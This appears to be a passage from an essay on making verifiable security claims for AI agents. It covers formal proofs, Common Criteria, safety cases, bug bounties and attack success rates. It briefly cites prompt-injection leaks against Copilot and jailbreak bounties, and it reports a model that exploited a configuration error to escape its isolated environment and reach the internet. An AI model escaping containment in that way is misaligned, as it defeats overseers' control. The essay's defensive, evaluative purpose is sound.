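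Readers of a machine-checked proof need to check its specifications rather than the proof itself. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that readers have to trust. That is only 0.4% of the total, but few customers could read it. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) mentions that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand the seL4 correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures about it.

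Someone else can do that reading and publish the result. For example, the Ethereum Foundation hosts a review of a proof announcement about SP1, a system for showing that a program ran correctly. The announcement listed its assumptions at the end, including some nonstandard ones. The reviewer then read the code to separate what it proved from what it assumed, including any axioms (statements the proof checker accepts without proof).

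Now suppose a vendor has built an agent with an interpreter like CaMeL's, which checks every tool call against a policy, and the vendor has a proof about that interpreter. The figures in this version of the claim are also invented.

| Part | Full claim | What the vendor has to find out first |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Interpreter 2.0 in strict mode, with the twelve tools in the manual | Whether any add-on or debugging feature can call a tool without the interpreter |
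| Property | The interpreter never passes a value to a tool if the value's tags violate the customer's policy | Whether customers can write policies that express what they want |
| Attacker | Controls all outside text and has unlimited attempts, but can't change the user's request, the policy or the computer, and can't observe timing | How often users paste outside text into their requests |
| Choice of evidence | A proof checker accepted the theorem for the compiled interpreter; a named outside reviewer read all 9,000 lines of specifications | Whether the theorem covers the program customers run or only a model of it |
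| Result | The proof has no unlisted axioms; the agent completed 231 of 300 sample tasks (77%, 95% interval 72% to 81%) | Whether the sample tasks resemble what customers do |
| Refutation | A logged tool call that violates the policy, or an assumption that is false in the default installation | Whether the logs record enough for an outsider to demonstrate a violation |
| Expiry | Any change to the interpreter, compiler or supported processors | How long it takes to redo the proof |
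| Response | The vendor publishes the cause within 30 days and corrects the program or the list of assumptions | Who decides which of the two to correct |

A security claim backed by a proof doesn't have to report a success rate for the attacks the proof rules out. The claim includes the number of completed tasks because an interpreter that refused every tool call would also satisfy the theorem, but it couldn't complete any task that requires a tool.

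False assumptions need their own entry under "Refutation". Without one, the vendor could answer every successful attack by saying that it violated an assumption, and no attack could ever refute the claim. Even formal proofs can depend on false assumptions. Böhme describes research in which Bognar and colleagues examined two processor designs that others had formally proved secure, identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, and showed how an attacker could exploit each one.

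The vendor should be responsible for the assumptions it controls, such as whether every tool call passes through the interpreter. Customers have to be responsible for their own policies. A short version for the product page might read, "Outside text can't make this agent break the data rules you set, as long as the listed assumptions hold," and would have to be followed by a link to the list. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will act correctly, because a forged email can still supply false data that the policy accepts.

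### Security targets and safety cases

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has required something close to this format since the 1990s. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which identifies the product and its version, the threats it should counter, the functions that protect against them, and assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory then evaluates the product against that document, and a national authority issues the certificate. For vulnerability testing, the standard grades attackers by factors such as expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and available time.

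A security target has most of the eight parts, but a certificate can still mislead someone who hasn't read the target. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 for requirements that assumed a well-managed group of users who were not hostile. The certificate was accurate, but a customer who connected the system to the internet could easily have misunderstood it. Common Criteria also fits LLM products poorly, because an evaluation usually takes months and applies to one version, and a security target has no standard place for a function that works 98% of the time.

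Safety cases are better suited to uncertain evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case has to show why the evidence supports the conclusion. For the email assistant, it would have to argue that the tester's attacker resembles real ones and that a risk of up to 1% is acceptable for a mailbox.

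OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases for its most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called them an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still working on a framework. It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards for research, employee use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

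The public can read early guidelines for safety cases and a general account of OpenAI's safeguards, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case for any model. Outsiders therefore can't examine the argument from evidence to conclusion, which is the main thing a safety case adds.

Some statements in the November account are still definite enough to check. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. A single slower stop would refute the claim. To judge how likely that is, a reader would need to know how many stops OpenAI has timed and how long the slowest took. EconoTimes also notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. Such a claim would have been unwise, because a model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet a few weeks earlier.

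### Claims that improve by failing

A refuted claim is still useful if the vendor learns from it. Böhme bases a general account of security on this idea. He argues that people must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. His nine reasons concern the choice of properties, the limits of reasoning about software, and the people and institutions involved.

One reason is that nobody can list every property a system needs, and some become obvious only after they have been violated. In 2018, Google introduced an Android tool for cropping images that hid the cropped part but left its data in the file. Someone who shared a cropped picture of a credit card might also have shared the number. Researchers pointed this out five years later.

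Böhme borrows his answer from two philosophers. Karl Popper held that scientific theories advance when people refute them and propose better ones, and Imre Lakatos described mathematics in a similar way, with counterexamples forcing mathematicians to sharpen their definitions and theorems. Böhme proposes that security claims should develop by the same process:

1. Build a protection for a piece of software.
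2. Look for evidence that the software is insecure despite the protection, for example through a bug bounty.
3. Fix the software, work out why the protection failed, and change the protection so that it handles the most general version of the failure.
4. Return to step 2.

For a proof, he describes the state of the work as ⟨S, A, P, F⟩, where S is the system, A the assumptions, P the properties and F the formal framework. When an attack succeeds against a verified system, at least one of A, P and F must have been wrong or incomplete. The researchers first correct these until the attack shows up in the formal model. Then they fix S, prove it again and invite new attacks. By this method, the right response to Spectre is to add timing to the properties of seL4, and researchers are now trying to do that.

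This fits the OAEP story, in which Shoup's counterexample led to a better theorem. It is less reassuring about filters, because the third step is so hard. A protection can be repaired many times and remain easy to beat with a new attack. After Microsoft searched for variants, for example, two later attacks on Copilot leaked data through images again. In the 2025 retest, defenses that researchers had trained on known attacks had the same weakness.

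A vendor can also hide failures by quietly narrowing its claim after each attack, so that the current version is always unrefuted. To prevent this, it could keep every earlier version public, with the date and reason for each change. Apple's tamper-evident log of PCC software shows that a company can make such a record hard to alter. The open-source projects partly do this already, since their policies are usually in public repositories that preserve old versions.

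Böhme regards a bug bounty as a kind of economic guarantee, because it shows how much money a company can offer for an attack without anyone claiming it. But an unclaimed reward well below what an attack is worth elsewhere may only mean that the people who could claim it have better offers. Böhme cites research in which brokers offered $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete attack on a phone. Anthropic's $15,000 bounty was therefore weak evidence about attackers with much more at stake.

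### Does the detail help attackers?

Attackers can learn from a full claim which version to study, what knowledge the testers had and where the tests stopped, so a vendor might object to publishing one. Böhme answers with Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system should be secure even if everything about it is public. He argues that secrecy mostly discourages honest researchers who would have reported a flaw, while a determined attacker has the time and resources to get around the secrecy.

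Strictly, the principle applies to cryptography and allows one secret, the key. A classifier has nothing that corresponds to a key. Secrecy can give such a product some protection, as it did for MELON, but a vendor that relied on it would still need a figure for how well the product resists attackers who have practiced on it.

A vendor can make a checkable claim without anyone publishing the attacks. It can give counts and describe the kind of attacker while the testers keep the successful inputs private until there is a fix. The testers can also publish a digital fingerprint of the test set before they start. Another auditor who receives the files in confidence can then compute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody swapped the tests later. If a test reveals an open flaw, a short delay in publishing the details is reasonable, and the vendor should hold back the claim too.

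### Vague claims may sell better

The claim "Stops prompt injection" will often sell better than "0 of 300 scenarios, and the true share could be 1%". A careful vendor pays for testing and then appears less safe than a competitor that did none. Böhme cites Woods's argument that if buyers can't distinguish secure products from insecure ones, vendors have an incentive to sell insecure ones. Economists call this a lemons market, after the slang for a bad used car.

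For consumers, this objection is mostly right. Few people will compare two tables before choosing an assistant, however the tables are worded. Large customers have more power. A hospital or bank can list the eight parts in its request for bids and reject vendors that leave any blank. Governments gave vendors a reason to seek Common Criteria certificates by asking for them when buying software. Regulators can also act against a competitor whose claim implies more than its evidence supports, as the FTC did with Workado.

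A vendor can reduce its disadvantage by putting a short sentence on the product page and linking to the full claim. For the email assistant, the sentence could be "In an outside test in November 2026, an attacker with 100 tries at each of 300 scenarios got no data out." This is still good advertising, but the upper bound should be in the next sentence as well as in the linked table.

### Products change every week

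A cloud assistant may change several times while it is being tested. If every update invalidated the security claim, the company would have to run 30,000 new attack attempts each time, and the results might be out of date by the time they were ready.

Some security claims stay valid longer than others. A claim about a rule that ordinary code enforces, such as a ban on contacting unlisted hosts, needs new evidence only when that code or something it relies on changes, so replacing the language model does not affect it. An attack success rate can change whenever the model, the filters or the prompt instructions do. Vendors therefore have an incentive to enforce their most important promises in code.

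For the rest, a company can combine a large test at long intervals with a small one after each update. If no attack succeeds in 60 scenarios, the upper bound on the success rate is about 5%. That is too high to renew a claim of 1%, but a test of this size would probably reveal an update that had badly broken the protection. The company should publish both results and say which versions each covers.

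A security claim about a particular version is checkable only if customers can see which version they have, and Copilot's customers couldn't tell from the public record which version EchoLeak had affected. A vendor that can't give customers a version number could at least publish the dates of changes that affect security. If a product changes too fast for anyone to measure its resistance to attack, the vendor shouldn't advertise a percentage, because it has no current evidence for one.

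### Narrow claims can mislead by omission

The most serious objection is that a vendor could supply all eight parts and still leave customers with a false impression. Willison made this criticism of the Constitutional Classifiers bounty, which counted only universal jailbreaks. He was disappointed because a method that worked on some of the ten questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. It was true that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but an attacker may need only one dangerous answer.

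Anthropic chose this condition because it was most concerned about a method that would reliably give someone detailed help with a whole series of questions. But it could have kept the condition and also published how many participants got answers to one question, to two, and so on up to ten, so that readers worried about partial failures could judge for themselves.

Similarly, the email assistant's claim covers only data that reaches an outsider. An attacker who makes the assistant delete messages or write a false summary doesn't count as successful, however much harm results. The company should state this limit next to the claim and list any of its tests that went badly. Anthropic set a good precedent by publishing specifications for the programs it failed to verify.

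A vendor can't list everything it didn't test, so it has to choose which omissions to mention. It could show a few dozen customers a draft of the claim and ask which attacks they think the draft rules out. If many believe that a stranger's email can't make the assistant delete their messages, and nobody has tested this, the vendor needs to say so in the claim.
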